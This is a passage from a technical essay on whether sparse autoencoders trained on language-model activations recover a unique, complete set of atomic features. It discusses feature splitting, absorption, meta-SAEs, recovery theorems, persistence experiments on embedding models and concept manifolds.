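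A reconstruction latent has to replace latents in the smaller SAE, because adding it would count the same information twice. The researchers linked every pair of latents whose similarity exceeded the threshold, then exchanged each linked group in the smaller SAE for its counterpart in the larger one. They moved step by step from 768 latents to 12,288 by adding the novel latents and then swapping the groups. Additions raised L0, while swaps usually lowered it. Most swaps increased the error, but swaps reduced it on average, so a minority must have produced large improvements.

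The novel latents are strong evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete. Random variation between training runs explains little of the gap, since SAEs of the same size share 94% of their latents by the 0.7 standard. But all this is compatible with a canonical list. If the list had 10,000 features, a dictionary of 768 latents could not hold them all, and a larger one would include some that it missed.

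Some reconstruction latents in the larger SAEs closely resembled several latents in the smaller one, as though the larger SAE had combined them. These latents are harder to reconcile with the idea that dictionaries simply grow toward a full list. If enlarging a dictionary only split broad latents into narrower ones, each narrow latent would have one parent.

### How six features become nine latents

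Leask and colleagues explain the combinations with an example that also appears in Lewis Smith's essay *The 'Strong' Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong* (2024). A network represents coloured shapes with six features, three for colour (red, green and blue) and three for shape (circle, square and triangle). Every input has one colour and one shape. An SAE with six latents can have one latent for each feature, so that two fire on every input. An SAE with nine latents can have one for each combination, such as "blue square", so that only one fires on every input.

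Both codes can reconstruct the activations perfectly. If the six features have directions at right angles, each of length 1, the encoder for the combined latent is

$$z = \text{ReLU}\big((w_{blue} + w_{square}) \cdot x - 1\big).$$

On a blue square this gives $2 - 1 = 1$. On a blue circle it gives $1 - 1 = 0$, and on a red circle the ReLU turns $-1$ into 0. The decoder then adds $w_{blue} + w_{square}$. Using the nine combinations halves the number of active latents without reducing accuracy, so they score better on the training objective than the six features. They also score better with an L1 penalty, though by a smaller margin.

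Absorption happens for the same reason, but the earlier arithmetic assumed that one feature never appears without another. Composition does not need such a relationship, since any colour in this example can go with any shape, but it does need spare latents. This is consistent with the artificial experiment by Chanin and colleagues, in which an SAE with four latents recovered four independent features correctly. It had no fifth latent to represent a combination of two of them.

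The number of combinations grows quickly. With five properties of ten values each, there are 50 features and 100,000 combinations. No SAE can hold every combination of everything a language model represents, so the question is which ones are worth a latent. Suppose that the loss includes a penalty $\lambda$ for each active latent and the SAE has one latent to spare. Using it for a pair of features that occur together with probability $p$ saves $\lambda p$ on average, because one latent now does the work of two. Using it for a feature that the dictionary lacks, which occurs with probability $q$ and causes an error $e$ each time, improves the loss by $q(e - \lambda)$. The pair is the better choice if

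$$\lambda p > q(e - \lambda).$$

If $\lambda = 1$ and $e = 4$, storing a pair that occurs in 1% of inputs lowers the loss by 0.01, while learning a missing feature that occurs in 0.1% of inputs lowers it by only 0.003. So the SAE can lower its loss more by storing a redundant combination than by learning a new feature. As the dictionary grows, the features still missing from it become rarer, which favours combinations, but the combinations not yet stored become rarer too. This arithmetic doesn't determine which effect is larger in very large dictionaries.

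### Breaking latents into meta-latents

If large dictionaries contain many compounds, it should be possible to take them apart. Leask and colleagues tried this by training a second SAE on the first one's decoder directions. They call the second one a meta-SAE and its items meta-latents. It receives no text and no activations from the language model. Its training data are the vectors $w_1, w_2, \dots$ of the first SAE, and it approximates each one as a sparse sum:

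$$w_i \approx c + \sum_j m_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $v_j$ is the direction of meta-latent $j$, $m_{ij}$ is how strongly it contributes to latent $i$, and $c$ is a constant vector.

They applied this to the GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents, fewer than one for every twenty decoder directions it had to rebuild, so it could not store a copy of each and had to find directions that many latents share. It used an average of four meta-latents per latent, and after 2,000 passes through the data it explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions.

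The best-known example is a latent that fires on references to Albert Einstein. The meta-SAE rebuilds it from meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The meta-latents for a rugby latent include sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland, and words starting with R. Those for a latent about the Android operating system include mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

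The spelling components fit the case of "short". Someone labelling the Einstein latent from the texts on which it fires would have no reason to write "starts with E", yet the latent's decomposition includes that direction.

A few good examples could be cherry-picked, so the researchers also tested 1,000 random latents. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, first wrote descriptions of the latents and meta-latents. Then, given the descriptions of the meta-latents that made up one latent, it chose that latent's description from five options. It was correct 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The meta-latents are therefore usually related to the latent they make up. But the four wrong options described random latents, so knowing the general topic would often be enough. For example, "sports" would distinguish rugby from four unrelated topics without capturing how rugby differs from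 cricket.

The meta-latents also resembled the latents of a similarly sized ordinary SAE, which had 3,072. When the researchers replaced the meta-SAE's directions with the closest ones from ordinary SAEs and retrained its encoder, it rebuilt the large dictionary almost as well as before. This is the best evidence for their claim that latents in large SAEs are often combinations of latents in smaller ones. It also means that, at least for this model, it would be a mistake to read the 49,152 latents as a list of basic parts.

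### What the other 45% could be

About 45% of the variance in the decoder directions remains unexplained. Some of it may come from parts that too few latents share to be included in a dictionary of 2,304 parts, and some may be an accident of training. But some may be specific to each latent. For example, science, fame, German and astronomy describe Johannes Kepler as well as Einstein, which leaves only a capital E to distinguish them.

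If a component specific to Einstein remains after removing everything he shares with other people, that component could be an atomic feature. The Einstein latent would then combine this feature with others that usually accompany it, just as an absorbing latent for "short" combines the word with its first letter. So the decomposition can show that the latent is a compound without showing that the model has no Einstein feature.

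The two halves of the argument also overlap, because a compound like the Einstein latent could count as novel by the GPT-2 threshold even if a smaller dictionary already contained all of its parts. A latent made of two equal parts at right angles has a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71, with each, just above the threshold of 0.7. With three such parts the similarity is 0.58, and with five it is 0.45, both low enough to count as novel. The direct tests still show that novel latents add new information on average, but 43% is an uncertain estimate of how much of the larger dictionary is new.

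Not every compound latent is a fault. In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) trained an SAE together with a meta-SAE and penalised the SAE for directions that the meta-SAE could easily rebuild. A moderate penalty made latents somewhat easier to interpret but worsened reconstruction. The strongest penalty reduced reconstruction quality further and made latents fire together more often than in an ordinary SAE, the opposite of its intended effect. Levinson's explanation is that some directions overlap because the things they represent are related. Levinson also remarks that giving Einstein a latent may be worthwhile even if that latent is a compound.

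### The network may have a list that the SAE misses

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete set of atomic features. Their evidence comes from two small language models, and the meta-SAE results come from GPT-2 alone. They acknowledge they did not test very large SAEs, such as the one with 34 million latents that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. They are also uncertain whether canonical units exist, and recommend looking for them by other methods.

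That last position is consistent because an SAE can get the list wrong even when the network has a definite one. *Activation Space Interpretability May Be Doomed*, a post from the research organisation Apollo Research, shows how, using a smaller version of the coloured shapes example. A network represents two colours and two shapes, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. Its own features are therefore the two colours and the two shapes. An SAE with four latents has enough room for these four features, but it will learn the four colour-shape combinations instead, because then only one latent fires at a time rather than two. Changing the sparsity penalty would probably not help, because the combinations are the sparser code at any setting.

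In this example the dictionary is the right size and the reconstruction is perfect. Someone who looks only at the activations can't detect the error, because the reason for preferring colours and shapes is how the later layers use them. The post distinguishes features of the activations, which describe statistical patterns in them, from features of the model, which the model uses in its computations.

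A second example shows that activations can also contain more than the network uses. Suppose that ten neurons together approximate $x^2$, and the next layer reads only the weighted sum that gives the answer. Only one direction in the ten-dimensional space then matters, and the other nine are by-products of the calculation. An SAE trained on the neurons gets no information about which direction the next layer reads, so the directions it finds probably won't include that one. Since they all depend on $x$, their labels might still look sensible.

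Stitching measures how well dictionaries rebuild activations, and meta-SAEs measure how well one set of directions rebuilds another. Neither method measures which directions the network's later layers use. The results are good evidence that an SAE's list depends on its size, but only weak evidence about whether the network has a list of its own. Apollo's researchers assume that it does. They write that a model "surely has some ground truth set of features it uses", but they offer no proof, and their examples start from networks whose features they stipulate.

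### Smith's doubts about a complete catalogue

Smith, who was working on interpretability at Google DeepMind when the essay appeared, questions this assumption. The essay distinguishes two forms of the linear representation hypothesis. The weak form is that networks represent many things as directions, which Smith considers well supported. The strong form is that networks represent things only as directions. If the strong form is true, and every direction has a single meaning that a person can understand in isolation, then a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the model. Smith thinks both conditions are probably false.

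One reason is that there is no obvious point at which to stop dividing concepts. "Dog" seems simple, but it could be a compound of the various breeds, and it is not clear whether "greyhound" or "dog" is simpler. Adding latents does not settle where to stop. Smith cites an observation by Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, that an SAE of unlimited width could learn one latent for each data point. Such a dictionary would have an L0 of 1 and almost no error, so its loss would be very low, although it would only list the training data. This is a serious problem for the conjecture that the true features are what the method returns as the dictionary grows without limit. At the least, the conjecture needs an extra condition that stops the SAE from memorising combinations.

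Smith compares the result to "Funes the Memorious", a story by Jorge Luis Borges about a man who remembers everything and cannot form abstractions. Funes gives each number its own name, and does not understand the narrator's objection that this is the opposite of a number system. A catalogue with a separate entry for every combination could similarly be precise but explain little.

The meaning of a direction may also depend on how the network uses it. A variable that counts the steps of an internal procedure would be a real part of the computation, but the texts that activate it might have nothing visible in common. In a small language model, Smith found latents that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural in one kind of sentence. Across the whole data set, many appeared to have a more specific role, so a fixed label would be misleading in one setting or the other.

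The essay's deepest objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can behave as though it knows something without representing it explicitly anywhere. If a chess player could move a knight only by looking up an internal statement of the rule, the player would need another rule for reading that statement, and so on without end. Some machinery must therefore produce legal moves without consulting a stated rule. Similarly, the chess program AlphaZero may choose a move because of a long search through possible continuations, and no single part of the program has to contain the reasons for the choice.

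Smith applies this to goals. Bacteria behave in ways that spread their genes, but nothing inside them represents that aim. If a language model pursued a goal in this way, no dictionary would contain a latent for it. This would make a list of features incomplete without making it arbitrary, since the directions the network does use could still form a single, privileged set.

These arguments establish possibilities, but they do not show that any particular language model represents its goals tacitly. Smith would be "fairly surprised" to find a literal tree search inside one, and also accepts that researchers have found many important things represented explicitly. Smith concludes that nobody should assume the strong hypothesis without evidence. That is fair, because the enumeration proposal requires the hypothesis to be true.

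In the comments below the essay, Smith writes that if networks have a definite set of features, a wide and well-tuned SAE should converge on it, perhaps with a visible change in the results at the right size. Smith knew of no evidence of this, even from toy models. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) have since reported some in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They found that about 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 latents reappear in every larger dictionary they trained, and they suggest that compounds are "molecules" that atoms replace as the dictionary grows.

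Smith has since become more confident that the strong hypothesis is wrong, at least in the form that requires every feature to have a clear human meaning. In a later review of the essay, Smith calls a version without that requirement more defensible, though still doubtful. Under that version, a network could have a definite list of features that nobody could interpret.

### Choosing a dictionary for the task

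Leask and colleagues advise that, if no dictionary size is correct in general, researchers should train dictionaries of several sizes and use whichever works best for the task. They give no rule for predicting the best size, and their tests suggest that there is no simple one. In one test, they trained probes, each using a single latent, to predict properties such as the sentiment of a product review or the language of a text. Across eight data sets, accuracy had no consistent relationship with dictionary size. In another test, they removed the latents most closely tied to one category and checked whether only that category became harder to detect. Larger dictionaries generally did worse on this test, though not every increase in size made the result worse.

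Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, trace the difficulty to how features are defined. They criticize researchers for requiring properties such as atomicity, uniqueness and completeness without first saying what the features are for. In their framework, a unit is atomic if an explanation does not need to divide it further, so whether a unit is atomic depends on how much detail the explanation needs. For example, "Einstein" may be a good unit for explaining how a model answers a question about relativity but a poor one for explaining how it spells his name. A dictionary that is too small for the chosen level of detail must omit or mix concepts, and one that is too large must contain unused or duplicate latents.

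This works when someone can check whether the dictionary is adequate for the task. A researcher who wants to detect French text can compare dictionaries of several sizes on labelled examples and keep the best. Smith similarly distinguishes existence proofs from exhaustive guarantees. A researcher can show that a model represents something worrying by finding it in one dictionary of any size. Someone who wants to show that it is absent has no labelled examples of the unknown feature to help choose the size.

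## The view that a finite list exists and larger dictionaries recover it

Choosing the right dictionary size would matter less if every larger dictionary kept the correct features of the smaller ones and added to them. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs behave this way if enough latents can be active at once. They state the linear representation hypothesis as a precise postulate, prove what dictionaries of different sizes should have in common if it holds, and test these predictions on real models. They checked the proofs by computer in the language Lean.

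### A network built from atoms

The postulate is that a model's activations on every input $x$ are exactly

$$f(x) = A z(x) = z_1(x)\,a_1 + z_2(x)\,a_2 + \dots + z_M(x)\,a_M.$$

The columns $a_i$ of $A$ are the directions of $M$ atomic features, each of length 1, and $z_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$, which is never negative. At most $K$ of the strengths are above zero on any one input. This is the sum that Elhage and colleagues wrote down, with one further requirement. For every vector $v$ with at most $2K$ nonzero entries,

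$$\lVert A v \rVert_2 \ge \gamma \lVert v \rVert_2,$$

where $\gamma$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If two different codes with $K$ active features gave the same activations, their difference $v$ would have at most $2K$ nonzero entries and $Av$ would be zero, which the inequality forbids. Anyone who knew $A$ could therefore work out which features were present.

The inequality still allows a finite list to be far too long for anyone to read. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) showed that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if a linear readout has to be able to access each one.

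The inequality also excludes some of the dictionaries that make a canonical list seem hopeless. A dictionary with one latent per data point has many nearly parallel directions, and subtracting one from another leaves almost nothing. In the coloured shapes example, four of the nine combined directions cancel completely:

$$(w_{blue} + w_{square}) - (w_{blue} + w_{circle}) - (w_{red} + w_{square}) + (w_{red} + w_{circle}) = 0$$

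The combined dictionary therefore breaks the rule as soon as two latents can be active at once. The conjecture about "true features" lacked an extra condition like this rule. But ordinary SAE training does not enforce the rule, and according to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), whether trained SAEs satisfy such conditions is poorly understood.

### Why no rival list would be as efficient

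Peng and colleagues prove that if a vocabulary of $M$ words can describe any situation in at most $K$ words, and the situations are varied enough, then any vocabulary with fewer than $M$ words needs at least twice as many words to describe some situation.

If a second dictionary also reproduces $f(x)$ exactly, has $M'$ directions with at most $K'$ active at once, and satisfies its own version of the inequality, then $K' \ge K$. If $M' = M$ and $K' = K$, the two dictionaries are identical apart from the order of their entries. If $M' < M$, then $K' \ge 2K$. The theorem does not exclude dictionaries with more directions than the atomic list, so the atoms are privileged because they are efficient, not because they are the only possible description.

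The proof of the last case links each atom to the rival directions needed to rebuild it. Any $K$ atoms can occur together, so a single set of $K'$ rival directions has to rebuild all of them, and the $K$ atoms together have links to at most $K'$ rival directions. If $K'$ is below $2K$, this limit guarantees that every atom can be paired with a different rival direction, so the rival has at least $M$ directions.

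For almost every choice of atomic directions, a much smaller rival does even worse. It needs

$$K' \ge 1 + (d-1)\,\frac{M - M'}{M}$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in the activation vector. With $d = 3{,}072$, leaving out 10% of the directions would mean at least 309 active latents on some input.

"Varied enough" is a strong condition because it requires every set of $K$ features to occur together on some inputs, with strengths that vary freely. The coloured shapes meet neither requirement, since red and blue never occur together and every strength is 1. This is why one combined latent can replace two features. Real text surely fails the first requirement too, because most sets of 32 unrelated topics never appear together in one passage. Peng and colleagues remark that such a strong conclusion could even count as evidence against the postulate, and they do not present the theorem as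 proof that atoms exist.

### What a dictionary that is too small should learn

A real SAE may have far fewer latents than the model has atoms, and it only approximates the activations. For this case Peng and colleagues prove what they call the recovery principle. Let $p_i$ be the prevalence of atom $i$, the probability that it is active on an input, and number the atoms from the most common to the rarest. The tail mass beyond a dictionary of $m$ latents is

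$$T(m) = p_{m+1} + p_{m+2} + \dots + p_M.$$

The dictionary recovers atom $i$ if

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m),$$

where $C$ is a constant that does not depend on $m$ or $M$. Recovery means that some latent points in nearly the same direction as the atom and, with a suitable threshold, fires on nearly the same inputs.

A dictionary that kept the $m$ most common atoms and ignored the rest would have an average squared error of at most $K\,T(m)$. The theorem assumes that training gets within a constant factor of the best possible dictionary, so the trained SAE's average error is at most a constant times $T(m)$. But an SAE that misrepresented atom $i$ would make a sizeable error on a fixed share of the inputs that contain it, so its average error would be at least a constant times $p_i$. When $p_i$ is large compared with $T(m)$, that error would exceed the upper bound, so the trained SAE can't misrepresent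 atom $i$.

This leaves open whether one latent represents the atom or several do so jointly. The proof first matches groups of atoms with groups of latents, then compares the overlaps between groups. If two groups of atoms share only "tennis", the matching groups of latents share exactly one latent, which must represent tennis.

That step works only if any two atoms sometimes appear separately. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents one word for the pair. The word saves space until the person has to describe a tree alone. If the two always appeared together, no amount of data could separate them.

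On this account, a growing dictionary keeps its entries for the common atoms and adds entries for rarer ones. Once it has room for all $M$ atoms, the tail mass is zero and the dictionary recovers every atom that occurs in the data.

### How many atoms the theorem covers

Word frequencies and many other frequencies in natural data roughly follow a power law, $p_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$, and *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests SAEs on artificial data, uses one by default for its features. For $\alpha > 1$ and a very long list, the tail mass is close to an integral:

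$$T(m) \propto \int_m^\infty t^{-\alpha}\,dt = \frac{m^{1-\alpha}}{\alpha - 1}$$

Putting this into the condition $p_i \ge C\,T(m)$ gives

$$i \le \left(\frac{\alpha-1}{C}\right)^{1/\alpha} m^{\,1 - 1/\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 2$ and 131,072 latents, the last factor is the square root of 131,072, or about 362. Ignoring constant factors, the theorem covers roughly the 362 most common atoms and gives no guarantee for about 99.7% of the latents.

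An exponent of 2 is probably too high. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how often latents fire in three SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and found exponents between 1.00 and 1.20. Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Terms*, trained SAEs on models built for text search and found latent frequencies close to Zipf's law, which has an exponent of about 1. The factor $m^{1-1/\alpha}$ is 362 at an exponent of 2 but only about 7 at 1.2, and at 1 it no longer grows with the dictionary. However, latent frequencies are only a proxy for the prevalence of atoms. Peter and Søgaard also found that the frequencies of the rarest latents fall off faster than a power law, which would make the tail lighter and the guarantee better.

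The values chosen in the proof make the constant $C$ larger than $10^{2900}$ when $K = 32$, so under a power law with a long tail, the theorem as proved does not cover even the most common atom in any dictionary anyone could train. It establishes only that larger dictionaries recover more atoms and that common atoms are recovered first.

Peng and colleagues think the bound is far from tight, because it has to hold for any dictionary with a low enough error, even an oddly arranged one. Their simulations support this. They made each vector of 512 numbers by adding 8 atoms from a list of 4,096, then trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents on these vectors. The SAEs recovered a much larger share of the atoms than the theorem guarantees. With an exponent of 1.6 and the correct number of active latents, about 95% of the latents in the smaller dictionaries had a counterpart with a similar firing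 pattern in every larger one.

In other simulations, reported in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on vectors of 64 numbers made from 256 known features. None of 200 runs recovered the full list, and neither did any of 3,300 further runs with a faster training method. Reconstruction was almost perfect, but the typical feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.5 to 0.7 with its closest latent, and 10 to 28 times as many latents were active as should have been.

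This does not contradict the recovery principle, which covers only dictionaries with at most $K$ active latents. But a common training recipe can produce a dictionary outside the theorem's scope even when the reconstruction error is very low. Plascencia's problem was also harder, with up to about 8 active features in 64 dimensions, compared with 8 in 512 for Peng and colleagues. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves full recovery only for extremely sparse features, where almost no input contains more than one.

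### Pets, cats and dogs

The recovery principle assumes that, for any two atoms, each sometimes appears without the other. This rules out a parent that is present whenever its child is. Peng and colleagues use the features "pet", "cat" and "dog" to explain what should happen when there is such a parent. Every text about a pet contains the feature "pet" and either "cat" or "dog", and the three features' directions are at right angles to each other.

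| Latents for the family | Decoder directions (before scaling to length 1) | Active per text | Error if all strengths are 1 | Average error if strengths vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 pet + cat + dog | 1 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 2 | pet + cat; pet + dog | 1 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 3 | pet; cat; dog | 2 | 0 | 0 |

With one latent, the SAE has a blurred "pet" detector that fires on every text in the family. With two, it has separate latents for cats and dogs but none that fires on all pets, so "pet" appears to have split. With three, the general latent returns, and the cat and dog latents no longer contain the general concept. Peng and colleagues call the mixed directions "molecules" and the temporary loss of the general latent "mesoscale splitting".

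If every strength is 1, as in the worked example, two latents already rebuild the texts perfectly, and a third can't improve on them. The parent should still return when strengths vary, as in the last column, where each varies independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A text might then be strongly about pets and only slightly about cats. A latent with a fixed half-and-half mixture cannot match such a text, so separate latents rebuild it better.

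Whether the parent latent returns also depends on how many latents can be active at once. If only one latent from this family can fire at a time, "pet" and "cat" can never fire on the same text, however large the dictionary is.

The hierarchical version of the recovery principle makes this general. Each family has a parent and two children, one of which is active whenever the parent is, and all the strengths vary separately. The SAE recovers the whole family if

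$$p_i \ge C\,T\!\left(\lfloor m/3 \rfloor\right),$$

where $p_i$ is the prevalence of the parent and $T$ now adds up the prevalence of the families beyond the $\lfloor m/3 \rfloor$ most common ones, since each family takes three latents. Here recovery applies only to when the latents fire. The directions are not unique, because for any $\lambda \ge 0$

$$z_p\,a_p + z_c\,a_c = (z_p + \lambda z_c)\,a_p + z_c\,(a_c - \lambda a_p).$$

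Both sides give the same activations. The latents on the right fire on the same inputs as the features on the left, but the child's direction is different.

Absorption corresponds to a negative $\lambda$. In the example of "short", the parent and child always had equal strengths, so $\lambda = -1$ turned the parent's latent off exactly when the child was present. When the child is stronger than the parent, $\lambda = -1$ would make the parent's latent negative, which an SAE does not allow.

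The theorem therefore predicts the least about all-or-nothing features. One such feature may well be whether a word starts with S, the concept with the best evidence for absorption.

### Three predictions on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. Embedding models turn a whole text into one vector so that computers can find texts with similar meanings. For each model, they trained nine Top-K SAEs, ranging in size from 512 to 131,072 latents, on about 90 million texts. They allowed 32 active latents in SAEs with up to 4,096 latents, 64 in those with up to 32,768, and 128 in the two largest.

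The first prediction is that many directions in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one. The researchers paired latents one to one and counted a pair as a match if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7. The last column of the table gives the results of the same test with 128 active latents in the smaller dictionary.

| Dictionary size | Larger dictionaries to match | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron | With 128 active: Gemini, Nemotron |
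|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 8 | 303 (59%) | 259 (51%) | 43%, 41% |
| 4,096 | 5 | 2,974 (73%) | 2,841 (69%) | 59%, 64% |
| 32,768 | 2 | 15,881 (48%) | 12,750 (39%) | 39%, 42% |

About 70% of the directions at size 4,096 persist, and the number of persistent directions grows about fiftyfold from the smallest dictionary in the table to the largest. Both results fit a growing core and are hard to explain if every enlargement divides up the whole dictionary from scratch.

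The theory also implies that common latents should persist more often than rare ones, and they do. At dictionary sizes from 16,384 to 65,536, a randomly chosen persistent latent is more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one in 80% to 92% of comparisons. This supports the theory less than it seems to, because almost any learning method would be more consistent about patterns that occur more often in its training data.

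The other 30% are a problem if the aim is a complete list. According to the theory, they can be molecules, which a larger dictionary should break up. But at size 32,768, more than half of the directions fail to persist, although they have to match those in only two larger dictionaries. The dictionary of 131,072 can't be compared with a larger one, so nobody knows how many of its latents are stable.

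A cosine similarity of 0.7 is also a loose standard for matching atoms. The molecule "pet + cat" has a similarity of 0.71 with "pet", so it would count as a match. More generally, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two latents can have identical directions and never fire on the same input, or have directions at right angles and always fire together, even when both SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly. Peng and colleagues partly addressed this concern by repeating their test with firing patterns. In that test, 60% of the Gemini latents and 66% of the Nemotron latents persisted at size 4,096.

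The second prediction is that dictionaries trained on different texts should share the atoms that are common in both texts. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on five collections, including one built from Wikipedia and one without it. Between 26% and 59% of the directions matched across any two collections. With principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, at most 15% matched, and usually almost none did. So similar data alone does not guarantee the overlap, though principal components must be at right angles to one another and are a weak baseline.

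The researchers tested the third prediction, that large dictionaries recover parents and children together, on three hierarchies with known labels: the first one and two letters of 200,000 English words, the countries and continents of 69,182 cities, and the biological classification of 123,495 species. For each category, they picked the best single latent on half of the data and measured its F1 on the other half. Average F1 was highest at one of the two largest dictionary sizes at every level of all three hierarchies.

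No dictionary could reliably detect continents until the researchers embedded a question about each city's continent instead of just the city's name. If the input does not bring out a feature, that feature will be missing from the activations, and a larger dictionary cannot recover it.

Peng and colleagues also searched the largest Gemini dictionary for hierarchies, without using labels, and found 114,762 pairs of a broader and a narrower latent. One chain runs from food through potatoes to hash browns. The search only required the broader latent to fire on roughly 70% of the narrower one's inputs, so some of the broader latents could still have the kind of gap that absorption causes.

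### Did size bring the parents back?

Words that begin with "a" show the predicted loss and return. The table gives the recall on four groups of words for the Gemini latent closest to "starts with a".

| Dictionary size | Active latents allowed | "ah" words | "ab" words | "ap" words | "as" words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
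| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At size 2,048, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" covered most of the missing words. Their directions also contained some of the direction for "a", as the theory of molecules predicts. The largest dictionary has both the general latent and the specific ones. This contradicts the usual view, stated in *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026), that enlarging an SAE makes splitting worse.

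The general latent's direction hardly changed, but its recall fell sharply. Measured against the largest dictionary, the latent consists almost entirely of the direction for "a" in both the 512-latent and 2,048-latent dictionaries. Counting persistent directions would not detect the drop in recall, which is the change that matters most to someone relying on the latent's label.

The largest dictionary in the table is also allowed four times as many active latents, so size is not the only difference. When Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller dictionaries 128 active latents as well, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may mainly result from allowing too few active latents. If so, splitting should be easy to avoid, because the number of active latents is easy to change. The result also weakens the evidence that larger dictionaries recover lost parents, because the smaller dictionaries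 did not lose the parent when they were allowed the same number of active latents.

The same problem affects another of their results. In the dictionary of 32,768 latents, the directions for different "a" prefixes have a median similarity of 0.14, as they would if they all contained part of a shared "a" direction. At 131,072 latents the median is 0.01, which suggests separate atoms. But the number of active latents also doubled between the two dictionaries, so the larger dictionary size may not be what lowered the similarity.

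The theory requires the right value of $K$, and nobody knows it for a real model. The theorems assume that every input has the same number of active atoms, which is unlikely for texts that range from a single word to a long passage. The simulations tolerated some error in $K$, and Peng and colleagues say it would be important to know when $K$ is set correctly.

### A training objective under which splitting never ends

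In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) uses similar mathematics to reach the opposite prediction. Dorrell proves that a dictionary that is optimal under an L1 penalty cannot contain a latent that fires only when another one does. The optimal dictionary therefore either splits a parent latent into narrower ones or keeps a parent that doesn't fire when its child does. The splitting continues as the dictionary grows, until there can be one latent for each data point.

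The two theories differ on the pet example. As with "short", an L1 penalty is lower when one latent represents the mixture of "pet" and "cat" than when two separate latents do. If the strengths vary, a wider dictionary can lower the penalty further by adding latents for different proportions of pet and cat. Widening the dictionary never creates an incentive to return to "pet". Peng and colleagues give the SAE a fixed number of active latents with no penalty for using them, and their inequality rules out large numbers of nearly parallel directions.

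Dorrell checked the prediction on an SAE for GPT-2 small. On text like the training data, it held for all of the roughly 14 million ordered pairs among 3,700 latents. This result is compatible with the 114,762 pairs in the Gemini dictionary, since Dorrell's condition allows a narrower latent to fire alone occasionally. But it means that with at least one common training method, enlarging an SAE will not recover parents and children.

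Both theories attribute splitting to the SAE and its training, and Dorrell rejects splitting as evidence that networks lack hierarchies. This removes an argument against a finite list but gives no reason to believe one exists, because an SAE can be made to converge on stable units whether or not the network uses them.

### From embeddings to text-generating models

The experiments cover two embedding models but not the residual streams of models that write text, which Peng and colleagues call a natural next test. The difference could matter a great deal because an embedding is a finished summary of a text, trained so that simple comparisons between vectors reflect meaning, while a residual stream also holds intermediate results for later layers. An SAE may miss the units that those layers use, as in Apollo's examples.

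The evidence from residual streams is less encouraging. Chanin and colleagues found that absorption increased with dictionary size in Gemma-2-2B. They counted absorption by individual words, while Peng and colleagues measured recall over groups of words with the same first two letters, so a latent could score high recall and still miss particular words. Nobody has checked whether allowing more active latents in the larger dictionaries would reverse the trend.

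The results also do not give a value for $M$, because average recovery was still best at or near the largest dictionary size tested, and the experiments showed no size at which a dictionary stopped finding new features. All three predictions could also hold for a model that only approximately satisfies the postulate, such as one with a stable core of separate features and others that vary continuously. Peng and colleagues reply that a few atoms with overlapping activity can produce continuous shapes, such as a ring of calendar dates.

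## The view that some concepts are continuous and any list only samples them

The atomic features of Peng and colleagues each have a single direction. That suits a concept such as "mentions cats" better than temperature or colour, which can take any value in a range. A network might instead represent such values as positions on a curve or surface in activation space, which researchers call a feature manifold. A dictionary of single directions can then only sample the manifold, and adding latents makes the sample finer but never completes the list.

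Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, replace the usual sum of directions with a sum of points:

$$x = m_1 + m_2 + m_3 + \dots$$

Each $m_i$ is a point on manifold $i$, and only a few manifolds contribute for any one input. An ordinary feature is the simplest case, in which the manifold is a ray starting at zero. Bhalla and colleagues use this description as a working model and do not claim networks satisfy it exactly.

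### Covering a circle with latents

Suppose that a network represents a concept by points on a circle of radius 1 centred on zero, all equally common. An SAE has $n$ latents for this concept, with directions of length 1 spaced evenly around the circle, and one of them fires at a time. If a point lies at an angle $\theta$ from the nearest latent, the best activation is $\cos\theta$, which leaves an error of length $\sin\theta$. The worst points lie halfway between two latents, where $\theta = \pi/n$:

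$$\text{worst squared error} = \sin^2\!\left(\frac{\pi}{n}\right) \approx \frac{\pi^2}{n^2}$$

| Latents | Largest angle to a latent | Worst squared error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 45° | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 22.5° | 0.15 | 0.050 |
| 24 | 7.5° | 0.017 | 0.0057 |
| 100 | 1.8° | 0.0010 | 0.0003 |

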